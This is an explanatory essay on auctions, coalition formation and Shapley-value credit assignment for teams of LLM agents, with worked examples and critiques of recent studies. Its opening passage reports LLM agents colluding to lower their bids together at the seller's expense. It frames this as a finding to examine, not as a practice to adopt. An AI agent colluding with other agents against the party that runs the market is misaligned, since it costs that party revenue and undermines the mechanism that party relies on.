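With a fourth prompt, two agents lowered their bids together over ten rounds and kept nearly all the value. In one run, agent 1 cut its bid to 0.1 and agent 2 cut its to 0.2. Agent 1 then received only a third of the resource, but its profit rose from 0.5 to 0.57. It decided to stay at 0.1 because both agents would earn 0.9 if agent 2 also bid 0.1.

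Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity, but the fourth prompt explained that lower bids would save everyone money, set low bids as the goal, and told the agent to match a low bidder and punish a high one. The experiment is good evidence that the model can follow such a strategy, but weak evidence that it would come up with one.

This cooperation also comes at the seller's expense. Cutting all bids by the same factor leaves every share unchanged, so it recovers none of the lost value that Johari and Tsitsiklis describe. Yao and colleagues count only the agents' profits after payment, which are highest when payments are close to zero. Matching bids can make the division worse. If A values the resource at 2 and B at 1, the equilibrium gives A two-thirds of it, for a total value of 1.67. If both bid 0.1, each gets half, and the total is 1.5. When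 the shop owns all the agents, it loses nothing from low payments, but it does lose value if the resource is divided poorly.

When there were more than two agents, they cooperated if they could see each agent's bid but acted erratically if they saw only the sum of the bids. This happened even though an agent needs only the sum to calculate its profit. A seller worried about collusion could therefore publish only the total, but the bids might then be erratic.

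### What happened to computing markets

Researchers have tried to sell computer time by auction for decades. In the 1960s, users of a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time, traded blocks of time in a "futures market" run by hand. Interest in pricing soon faded. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, gives two reasons: the schemes were too complex for the benefit they brought, and most shared computers had cooperative users and a single controller. Most agent teams today are in much the same position as those shared computers.

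*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) built a market for idle time on networked workstations. Each machine sold its next slice of time in a sealed-bid, second-price auction, and programs bid from a steady income provided by their users. Prices rose with demand. When two equally funded programs shared six machines, time cost about a third of a cent per second. The price doubled after a third program joined with twice the funding of either.

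But prices were volatile. In a simulated series of auctions with three bidders whose incomes were $1, $2 and $3 per round, the price averaged $6 but kept swinging between $3 and $8. The bidders won time in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.43, which is close to the ratio of their incomes, but only over a long period. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that a machine could divide its time in proportion to income without an auction. This gives the expected shares immediately, with a stable price and fewer messages. The Kelly rule gives the same division if each program pays its whole income.

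Proportional shares have their own weakness when users don't have to give anything up for them. On PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers for research, they led to what *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* calls a "tragedy of the commons". Shneidman and colleagues report that demand reached many times the system's capacity and that overlapping use could make some experiments impossible. They thought markets could help in such systems because many self-interested parties competed for scarce machines, no committee could judge every job, and the owners had little incentive to add capacity. Bidding languages, software for choosing winners and tools for enforcing shares had also improved. Even so, they saw several obstacles to adoption:

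- A community has to state its policy openly. An auction that seeks the greatest total value is the wrong tool if people would rather favour small experiments or groups with few resources. The American telecommunications regulator had a clear mandate from Congress to allocate radio licences efficiently, but computing researchers had none.
- Sellers can't easily separate the resources. Memory is useless without some processor time, and a program that runs short of memory starts using the disk, which can slow it down drastically. The seller has to offer minimum bundles or accept side effects that nobody bid for.
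- Buyers can't easily predict their needs. A program's use of resources can vary greatly with its input, and users may have to bid minutes or days in advance. If they ask for too little, the job runs badly, and if they ask for too much at the same price, they are less likely to win.
- Artificial currencies need constant care. Heavy users run out of money, others hoard it or leave with it, and new users' starting credit causes inflation. Many people also won't sell anything for a currency they can't exchange. Real money would avoid much of this, but researchers dislike losing machine time to richer colleagues. (Shneidman and colleagues remark that research grants may already have this effect.)
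- Users struggle to put a value on what they want. Few can say what four hours of processor time are worth a week before a conference deadline, and valuing every possible bundle would take far too long.
- The bidding interface had received almost no attention, although it probably has the greatest effect on whether users accept the system.

They added that people may simply prefer an easy rule, such as first come, first served, even if it allocates resources less well.

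*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions inside Google, in which engineering teams used "budget dollars" to trade processors, memory and disk space in different data centres. The auctions sold long-term quotas, so teams didn't have to bid for each job. The interface translated a team's needs into amounts of each resource and showed current prices. Google wanted teams to move from crowded clusters to emptier ones, so it set higher starting prices where demand was high.

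Each team submitted a set of acceptable bundles and the most it would pay for any one of them. A program then raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply, recalculated which bundle each team would choose, and repeated this until no shortage remained. Stokely and colleagues chose this method over VCG because it was fast and charged everyone the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, it took a few minutes. But the method doesn't guarantee the greatest total value.

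Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were because moving their software would have been expensive, a cost Google's managers could hardly have known for every team. Bidders also learned quickly, and the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1% over three auctions.

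They also learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next. The teams had interests of their own, even though they worked for one company. In response, Google designed a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated requests. By 2015, the company's cluster manager, Borg, ran jobs by priority within quota limits, according to a summary of *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*. The quotas could still be auctioned under such a system, but once a team has its quota, bids don't determine which job runs next.

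## Forming teams of agents

Before the shop divides compute among its agents, it has to decide which agents to run and which should work together. Cooperative game theory approaches this through the characteristic function *v*, which gives the value of each group of agents. In the repair job, *v* was $11 for coder B alone, $13 for coder B and the tester, and $15 for those two and the planner.

### When another agent lowers the value

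A characteristic function is superadditive if two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging:

*v*(*S* ∪ *T*) ≥ *v*(*S*) + *v*(*T*)

The figures for the repair job meet this condition. When it holds, choosing a team is trivial, because all the agents together (the grand coalition) produce the most. The usual argument for assuming the condition is that the members of a merged coalition can always act as they did separately. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) object in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* that merging brings its own difficulties. The agents have to exchange messages, a joint plan can be harder to compute than two separate ones, and time may run out before they have coordinated.

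Suppose each pair of agents in a team spends $1.50 on reading each other's messages. B and the tester are then worth 13 − 1.50 = $11.50. Adding the planner brings the number of pairs to three, so the team is worth 15 − 4.50 = $10.50, which is less than B produces alone. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so this cost grows roughly with the square of the team's size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured the same growth in token use. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on questions about logic and abstract algebra also fell by 27% as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

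*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and total computing budget. The best team result was 80.8% above the single agent's, on a financial analysis task that splits easily into parts. The worst was 70% below, on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results.

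A larger group of agents can also complete more tasks while working less efficiently. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 to 20 agents, most models completed more tasks in total, but efficiency scores fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

An extra agent may add little simply because it resembles the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, convert *N* agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

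*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. When copies of a small Qwen model debated hard multiple-choice questions, *ρ* was about 0.85, so 30 agents counted as 30/25.65 ≈ 1.2 independent agents. This number measures variety, not accuracy, so 30 agents that all gave the right answer would count as one. Only mixing models from different families raised the limit. A pilot with up to five agents predicted the figures for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%, so a designer can estimate the limit without testing a large team.

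### Splitting agents into teams

A shop with several jobs may want several teams. The problem is then to divide the agents into separate groups with the greatest total value, which researchers call coalition structure generation. Suppose three agents are worth 5, 4 and 3 alone, A and B are worth 10 together, A and C 7, B and C 9, and all three 13. There are five ways to divide them:

| Teams | Total value |
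|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 12 |
| A with B, C alone | 13 |
| A with C, B alone | 11 |
| B with C, A alone | 14 |
| All three together | 13 |

The most valuable pair is A and B, but the best division leaves A alone.

The number of divisions, or partitions, grows very quickly. Let *P*(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to divide *n* agents into *k* teams. The last agent either joins one of *k* existing teams or forms a new one, so

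*P*(*n*, *k*) = *kP*(*n* − 1, *k*) + *P*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

Adding up over all *k* gives 5 partitions for three agents, 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for twenty.

Dynamic programming solves small groups first and reuses the answers, so it doesn't have to check every way of dividing the agents into teams. The best value for a group is either its value as one team or the sum of the best values of two parts, whichever is larger. In the example, the best values for the pairs are 10 for A and B, 8 for A and C (who do better apart), and 9 for B and C. The method then compares 13 for a single team with 3 + 10, 4 + 8 and 5 + 9, and picks the largest, 14. It takes about 3ⁿ steps for n agents, because each agent can be in the first part, in the second part or outside the group. That is about 59,000 steps for ten agents and 3.5 billion for twenty. But it produces no answer until it finishes,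 as Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*.

An anytime algorithm can stop early and return the best partition found so far. Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm first checks the grand coalition and every division into two teams, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, or 512 for ten agents. Every coalition appears once among these. If no coalition has a negative value and the most valuable one is worth *m*, the best partition found is worth at least *m*. The optimal partition has at most *n* teams, so it is worth at most *nm*, and the one found is worth at least 1/*n* of that optimum. No method can guarantee any fraction of the optimum after checking fewer partitions, because a coalition it has not checked could be worth any amount.

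For ten agents this guarantees only 10% of the optimum. Checking one more partition, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee to 20%, but progress then slows. With 24 agents, a guarantee of 25% requires checking more than 22 trillion partitions.

Rahwan and colleagues made the search much faster by grouping partitions by their team sizes. For each pattern of sizes, adding the highest coalition value for each team's size gives an upper limit on the value of the best partition, and adding the average values gives a lower limit. In the example, a pair and a single agent can't be worth more than 10 + 5 = 15, and the best such partition is worth at least 12.67. The algorithm discards patterns that can't beat the best partition found so far and searches the rest. For 27 agents, it found the optimum in 0.175% of the time the fastest dynamic programming method needed.

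For language-model agents, finding the value of each coalition is the harder part. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions, and testing each one on 50 past repairs at $3 per repair would cost the shop about $153,000. The structure of the work can rule out many coalitions in advance. In a seven-agent workflow in *HiveMind* (2025), only 49 of the 128 subsets could produce any output, so the others could be assigned a value of zero without testing. The calculation also assumes that a team's value doesn't depend on what other teams do, which is wrong if they share a rate limit.

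### Stability and the core

Agents with different owners also have to agree on how to divide the proceeds, or some of them may leave. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. In a core division, the agents' shares must add up to the grand coalition's value, and the members of every smaller coalition *S* must together receive at least *v*(*S*), the value they could obtain on their own.

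Sometimes no division meets these conditions. Suppose three firms each rent out one coder, and any two of the coders can finish a job worth 1. One coder alone can't do it, and a third adds nothing. Each pair must then receive at least 1:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 1

Adding these up gives 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) ≥ 3, so the shares must total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty. If the first two firms agree to take half each, the third can offer the first 0.6 and keep 0.4. The second can then offer the third an even split, and the bargaining can go on forever.

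*Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) gives an example with three agents, in which the three pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70 and all three agents together are worth 120. The core contains only one division of the 120, which gives the agents 50, 40 and 30, and it would be empty if the total were any lower. The core is never empty when an agent adds at least as much to a larger team as to any smaller team within it. In general, even determining whether the core is empty is NP-hard.

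For the shop, an empty core means that some group of firms always has a reason to renegotiate. A firm might withdraw its coder halfway through a repair, and the team would lose everything the coder had learned about the code. A contract can prevent this by penalizing firms that leave. If the three firms split the payment equally, any two together receive 2/3 and could gain 1/3 by leaving, so a penalty of 1/3 removes the incentive. The shop could instead add 0.5 to the payment and give each firm 0.5.

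None of this matters much when the shop owns all the agents, because they can't leave and their shares are only bookkeeping. Rahwan and colleagues also consider dividing the proceeds less important among cooperative agents, whose main problem is finding the partition with the greatest total value.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents running on models from 2024 choose their own teams. They counted a partition as stable if no single agent preferred to move. Unlike the core, this test ignores groups that leave together. With a prompt that made agents compare skills and coordination costs, 73.2% of the trials ended in a stable partition, compared with 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% with a plain question.

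These figures show that the agents' stated preferences became more consistent, but not that the agents found good teams. Guo and colleagues value a team of *k* agents at the average of its best skills minus 0.15*k*^1.3, and divide this value equally among its members. By this formula, each of the six agents is worth 0.51 to 0.57 alone and would receive at most 0.20 in any team, so the only stable outcome is for all six to work alone. But Guo and colleagues tested stability using the agents' own answers, and they describe one agent joining a team of two on the way to a supposedly stable result.

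### Adding agents by marginal value

A shop with one job doesn't need to compare partitions. It can start with a small team and add agents as long as each is worth its cost. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, formalises this with a net utility for each coalition *C*:

*U*(*C*) = *V*(*C*) − Σ *c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ measures the resources used to activate agent *i*, mainly tokens and computing time. *V* is the expected quality of the work, minus weighted penalties for delay, the risk of errors or unsafe actions, and duplicated work. An extended version also subtracts a penalty *c*ᵢⱼ for every pair of agents that exchange messages, so the optimiser selects both the members and the links between them.

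The rule for contacting another agent is to do so only if

*V*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*C*) > *c*ᵢ

Eslami's router starts with no active agents. It finds the agent that would add most to *V*, activates it if the gain exceeds its cost, and repeats this until an agent fails the test.

Suppose all the shop's coders attempt the $20 repair at the same time, they fail independently of one another, and a free, perfect tester picks out a working patch.

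| Coders | Chance that a patch works | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $12.00 |
| B | 70% | $11.00 |
| C | 40% | $7.00 |
| A and B | 97% | $10.40 |
| A and C | 94% | $11.80 |
| B and C | 82% | $12.40 |
| A, B and C | 98.2% | $9.64 |

The router picks A first, because A adds $18 for $6. B would then add only $1.40 for $3, so the router stops at a net value of $12. It misses the better team of B and C because it never removes an agent.

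A worse error can occur when agents have different costs. On a repair worth $5, A would add the most value, $4.50, but costs $6, so the router stops without hiring anyone, even though C would add $2 and costs $1. Ranking agents by gain minus cost would fix this.

Eslami's guarantees apply to related problems, not to this router. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one inside it. If the number of agents is capped and only quality counts, adding the most useful agent each time achieves at least 63% of the best quality. A randomised algorithm that considers both adding and removing agents achieves half the optimum on average, provided no coalition has a negative net utility. Eslami also proves that an agent's marginal contribution to any team lies between what it would add as the last member and what it would add as the first.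 So does its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining.

The evidence for the router itself comes from a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 artificial tasks, without any language models. The router achieved 99.5% of the best possible utility with an average of 1.96 agents, compared with 38.8% for activating all eight and 67.1% for a random team. But the simulated penalties for duplicated work favour small teams. Every agent also costs the same, so the error that arises with unequal costs can't appear.

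The router did much worse when Eslami changed the assumptions. Its result fell to as little as 66% of the optimum when he added bonuses for pairs of agents that work especially well together, because the router evaluates agents one at a time. It fell to 79% when the estimated values had large random errors. Both conditions are likely in practice, because a tester is worth nothing without a coder and nobody knows in advance exactly what either will add.

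Other parts of the paper are only proposals, including choosing the message links, contacting agents with a probability based on their predicted Shapley value, using VCG payments to make owners honest, and changing the team during a task. Eslami also leaves open whether the game has a core. Under diminishing returns, if the empty team is worth zero, the full team is worth at most the sum of what its members are worth alone. Unless the two are equal, the full team can't pay every member what that member could earn alone, so the core is empty.

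### Choosing members in practice

In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), a program picks three of 11 small open models to answer multiple-choice questions together. It adds one model at a time according to accuracy, how rarely the models fail on the same questions, and how differently they spread their probabilities over the answers. The chosen teams averaged 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for the three most accurate models and 71.9% for random teams. Most of the gain over random teams therefore came from accuracy alone. (With only 165 possible teams, the program could also have scored every one.)

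Leaving agents out can help too. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) trains a network to remove agents and to weight the links among the rest. When the network could no longer remove agents, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.2% on exam questions and from 95.0% to 91.6% on school mathematics. *BAMAS* (2025) instead picks the strongest set of models that a budget allows, without considering how much their abilities overlap.

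*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the value of adding agents. In its main benchmark, agents receive a working program without its source code and have to write a program that behaves the same way. A lead agent can delegate planning, coding or testing to workers. Teams in which every agent ran on the strong model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much.

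Samway and colleagues divide a team's gain over a single agent by its extra cost. With Sol workers, using them for planning gained 3.8 points per extra $100, and no other use gained more than 2.4. With workers on the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, using them for planning gained 51 points per extra $100, but using them for coding lost 12. Cheap planners only gather information about how the program behaves, whereas the lead has to build on the code that cheap coders write.

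The returns also depended on the number of workers. Two cheap planners improved on the single agent's score by 3.2% and sixteen by 7.1%, so the first two added 1.6% each on average and the other fourteen less than 0.3% each. Each team size had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Extra coders and testers brought no gain beyond four. Letting agents message each other during the work didn't help, and lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by 4 to 7 points.

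The best role for extra agents depends on the task. Extra coders helped most on a second benchmark, where much of the planning is already done because the benchmark supplies the file layout and function outlines.

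## Dividing credit among agents

Comparing teams of different sizes shows what an extra agent adds, but it does not divide credit for a team's result among its members. The shop needs to divide that credit if it has to pay three firms for one repair or wants to know which agent to retrain.

Suppose a coder working alone fixes 40 of 100 test faults. It fixes 60 with either a planner or a tester, and 90 with both. A team without the coder fixes nothing. The coder's contribution depends on who is already on the team. It adds 40 fixes if it comes first, 60 if it joins the planner or the tester, and 90 if it joins both.

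### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. A team of three agents can assemble in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Coder adds | Planner adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, planner, tester | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Planner, coder, tester | 60 | 0 | 30 |
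| Tester, coder, planner | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 63.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The general formula groups the orders by the set *S* of agents that arrive before agent *i*:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v* is the characteristic function, *n* is the number of agents, |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in *S* come before *i*. For the coder these shares are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its value is 40/3 + 60/6 + 60/6 + 90/3 = 63.3.

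Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list the four axioms that single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full team. (This has nothing to do with the efficient outcomes of an auction.)
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
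- Linearity: an agent's credit for two jobs together is the sum of its credits for each.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. Linearity is the hardest to justify on grounds of fairness, and other rules also satisfy the remaining three.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one agent at a time and records how far the score falls. It gives the coder 90 and the planner and tester 30 each. These add up to 150, although the team scored only 90, because the method gives each agent full credit for any gain that depends on it, even when the gain also depends on others. When agents duplicate each other, the total is too low instead. If either of two coders could do the whole job, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero.

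The Shapley division in the example also lies in the core. The coder and the planner together receive 76.7 and could make only 60 on their own. A Shapley division doesn't always lie in the core, because the core can be empty.

### The cost of the calculation

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n agents. The empty coalition usually has a value of zero, which leaves 7 to evaluate for three agents and more than a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of arrival and average each agent's contribution across them. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of orders. For the coder, 100 orders give a standard error of about 2 points, and 400 give about 1 point.

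*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this sampling error in simulated games. With 500 random orders and up to 12 agents, the error stayed below 10% of the largest Shapley value. But 500 orders of 12 agents involve 6,000 coalition values, and only 4,095 coalitions exist, so an exact calculation would take no more computation. Sampling saves computation in larger teams. For 20 agents, 500 orders need at most 10,000 values, while an exact calculation needs about a million.

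Averaging over more orders doesn't reduce noise in *v* itself. If the shop estimates each coalition's score from 50 repairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points, which is large compared with the planner's entire credit of 13.3 points in the example.

### What a team does without its planner

A more basic difficulty is that *v* often has no definite value. The example assumes that the coder reads the complaint itself when there is no planner. But the software might stop when no plan arrives, or the shop might let a cheap model write the plan. Suppose the coder scores 55 alone and 85 with the tester when the cheap model writes the plan. The full team scores 90 in all three cases, but the credits differ widely.

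| If the planner is absent | Coder | Planner | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coder reads the complaint | 63.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Nothing runs | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| A cheap model plans | 72.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

None of these rows is the correct one. Each answers a different question about the planner, and whoever computes the credit has to choose.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used a small model, Llama3-8b, as the substitute. They split an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and ran all 16 combinations in which each module used either the model under test or Llama3-8b. The tasks ranged from online shopping to theorem proving. A module's credit therefore measures how much the tested model improves on Llama3-8b in that module, and the four credits add up to the full agent's gain over one that runs entirely on Llama3-8b. A module that is essential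 but easy gets little credit, because the small model can already do its job. This makes the measure suitable for deciding which module to upgrade, but less suitable for deciding how much to pay the planner.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to simulate an agent's absence from a team of separate agents. A program replays the recorded run up to the absent agent's first message. From there, a fixed substitute takes that agent's turns, and the other agents generate new messages. The value of the coalition is the score of the final output. A very weak substitute exaggerates a specialist's contribution, and a very strong one hides it. One suggested compromise is a smaller model of the same kind, such as a small chemistry model in place of a large one. Replaying saves little computation when the absent agent is the planner, since planners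 usually send the first message. The paper contains no experiments, so how well the method works is unknown.

### Measuring value from real teams or from a single run

The problem of the substitute disappears if every coalition actually does the task. Pei and colleagues built such a system for trading 13 cryptocurrencies. One agent studies prices, another studies activity on the blockchains, and a third studies the wider economy and market mood. Every day, each agent proposes a portfolio, each pair debates and proposes a joint one, and all three together produce another, which a fourth agent writes up. This gives one portfolio for each of the seven coalitions. The system can score them all against the day's prices, including those it doesn't buy.

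The value of a coalition combines its average return with its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by the volatility. Recent days count more. The system computes exact Shapley values, sets negative ones to zero, and uses the rest to weight the agents' proposals. Because early results are unreliable, it starts with equal weights and gradually mixes in the Shapley weights. On day *t* the Shapley weights make up a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/30) of the mixture, which is 63% after 30 days and 96% after 100. Further rules adjust the weights for rising or falling markets and for an agent that is far ahead of the others.

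In a simulation on 1,037 days of past prices, the system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.51, compared with 1.14 for holding equal amounts of all 13 currencies and 1.32 for the best competing language-model system. The price agent alone had a slightly higher ratio of 1.54, but its largest loss from a peak was 47.5%, compared with 34.1% for the full system.

Little of this is due to the Shapley value. Pei and colleagues reran the final step on the recorded portfolios with different rules for weighting the agents. Equal weights gave a ratio of 1.374, and a standard rule that shifts weight towards agents with good past results gave 1.455. Removing only the Shapley credit from the full system lowered its ratio by 0.057, while removing the rule that sets how much cash to hold lowered it by 0.157. A software shop would also find the method hard to copy, because seven teams of coders would have to write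 and test seven patches, whereas seven portfolios, once written, can be scored from prices with almost no extra work.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that needs no extra runs. It applies to tasks with a marking scheme that gives points for separate items. For each item that earned points, a language model traces the content back through the messages to the agents that supplied it. A coalition's value is the total points for the items its members could have supported by themselves, and the method computes Shapley values from these values.

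Suppose an item is worth 6 points and requires a fact from a researcher and a sentence from a writer. The Shapley value gives each agent 3 points. If two researchers independently supplied the fact, the writer gets 4 and each researcher gets 1. Leave-one-out would give both researchers zero, because removing either one alone would not affect the item. An agent that only rephrased the fact gets nothing under either method if the writer could have used the original.

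Jiang and colleagues compared the results with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.81 for their method, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model that judged each agent's share directly. Their method needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the exact calculation. However, the test was easy because the three agents worked on separate parts of each question and didn't influence one another. In theory, the two kinds of value should agree under those conditions.

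When agents build on each other's work, there is no agreed division of credit to compare with. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested four such workflows by planting false statements in one agent's output at a time and measuring how far the final score fell. The ranking by score loss correlated with the ranking by credit at 0.87 for moderate and severe errors and at 0.61 for mild ones. Some agents contributed little content but could still ruin the result, because the others depended on them.

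The tracing itself held up fairly well. For 160 of the links it found, Jiang and colleagues deleted the supposed source and had the agent write its message again. The content that depended on the source appeared 96% of the time before the deletion and 2% after. When four other models did the tracing, their rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.82 or more, but the sizes of the credits changed. The rankings are enough to decide which agent to inspect first, but a firm paid according to the credits could reasonably object that its fee depended on the choice of tracing model.

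### Negotiated credit

Agents with different owners could also settle the division among themselves. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives self-interested agents a fixed format for offers, along with prompts that explain how to reason about contributions. During the task, each agent considers whether its next action helps or harms the others and asks for or offers a payment. Afterwards, the agents estimate their Shapley values from the record of the task and bargain over the reward.

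The agents divide the sum of all rewards earned during the task. The formula for an agent's share uses the same contribution for every coalition, namely the total minus what the team would have earned without that agent. Since the coalition weights add up to 1, the share equals this leave-one-out figure, not the Shapley value. In the coding example, the agents would start by claiming 90, 30 and 30 points and would have to negotiate a combined reduction of 60.

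In the simplest test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets another leave through a door and gain 10. Without negotiation, the agents never did this. With ordinary negotiation, they sometimes did. When the system used only its reasoning during the task, the agents cooperated but often divided the gain unevenly. With the full system, each agent received close to 4.5, its Shapley value.

A second test was a game in which four heroes fight a monster. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earns 0.5, so selfish heroes neglect the team. In three runs at the easiest level, agents drew the monster's attention once with ordinary negotiation and 17 times with the full system.

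The evidence that the agents divided the reward well is weaker. Over the three levels, their shares differed from the reference shares by 1.0 percentage point on average. When they reasoned only during the task, the difference was 2.4 points, worse than the 2.0 points an equal four-way split would have given. The reference shares match each hero's share of the team's total damage, healing and blocked attacks, and are not Shapley values.

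The last test used ChatDev, a simulated software company with six roles, on two small programs. Hua and colleagues compared the negotiated shares with ranges based on the amount of code, decisions, documents and fixes each role had produced. Seven of the twelve shares fell within their range. The chief technology officer received 25% for one program, although the top of its range was 11.7%. They did not compare negotiation with another method of dividing the reward. In the transcripts, some arguments about contributions were true but did not establish how large a share should be. For example, the programmer asked for 40% because "Without me, no app exists", which would justify 100% equally well.

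### Registering twice

A firm can manipulate the Shapley value by entering the same agent under two names, much as a bidder can use false names in an auction. Suppose either of two agents can do a job alone, so each gets half the credit. If a firm registers one of them twice, each of the three entries gets a third, and the firm collects two-thirds.

In the coding example, the same trick reduces the coder's credit. With two copies of the coder, the copies together get 55 instead of 63.3, and the planner and the tester get 17.5 each. As the number of copies grows, their joint credit falls towards 40, the score of the coder alone.

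The difference comes from the order of arrival. Only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and the first of two copies tends to arrive earlier than a single agent would. Arriving early helps when agents are substitutes, because no other agent has done the job yet, but hurts when they are complements, because the agents that make the coder more productive haven't arrived. Han and colleagues prove that under diminishing returns, an agent never lowers its total Shapley credit by copying itself.

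Yang, Mallick and colleagues write that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit under their scheme. This contradicts the symmetry axiom, which requires a perfect copy to receive as much credit as the original.

One alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight instead of averaging over orders. A firm that registers one extra copy receives the same credit as before, and with two extra copies it receives 25% less. But Banzhaf values needn't add up to the value of the team. In the example with two interchangeable agents, one extra copy leaves the cheating firm's credit at a half and cuts its honest rival's from a half to a quarter, and nobody receives the remaining quarter. If the shop scales the credits up to pay out the full amount, the cheating firm again receives two-thirds.

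A better defence is to treat all the agents of one firm as a single player. Copies then make no difference, but the shop has to know who owns which agent.

### Payment, training, diagnosis and pruning

The Shapley value is best suited to payment, because the credits add up to the sum the shop has to pay out. Manipulation also matters most when the credits determine payment. The contract has to define beforehand what counts as a team without the planner, since each firm would otherwise argue for the definition that favours it. It also has to specify whether *v* is net of the agents' running costs. If it isn't, an agent on an expensive model may earn less than it spends.

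In training, a learning algorithm uses the credits to determine which agent's behaviour to reinforce. The credits don't have to add up to a fixed total, and if one owner has all the agents, it has no reason to register any of them twice. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several methods. In one, a language model reads the whole record and assesses each agent, and in another, the model writes a program that computes the credits. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains agents with Shapley-based credit and reports average improvements of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods on four sets of research questions.

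Leave-one-out has an advantage here that is easy to miss. An agent can't affect the score of a team it doesn't belong to, so it can raise its leave-one-out credit only by raising the score of the full team. The same reasoning makes VCG truthful. The Shapley value also rewards an agent for doing well in teams that will never run. If the coder learns to plan for itself, so that it scores 60 alone and 90 with the tester, its Shapley value rises from 63.3 to 75 and the planner's falls to zero, but the full team still scores 90. (The shop may welcome this if it wants to save the cost of a planner.)

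Training can also use credit for single messages. Yang, Mallick and colleagues would have a judge mark each message +1, 0 or −1 and divide the agent's credit *φ* among its *k* messages:

*r* = *φ*(1/*k* + *λ*(*s* − *m*))

where *s* is the message's mark, *m* is the agent's average mark and *λ* sets how much the marks matter. If an agent has a credit of 0.3, three messages marked +1, 0 and −1, and a *λ* of 0.25, the messages get 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025. The total is 0.3 again, whatever the judge decides.

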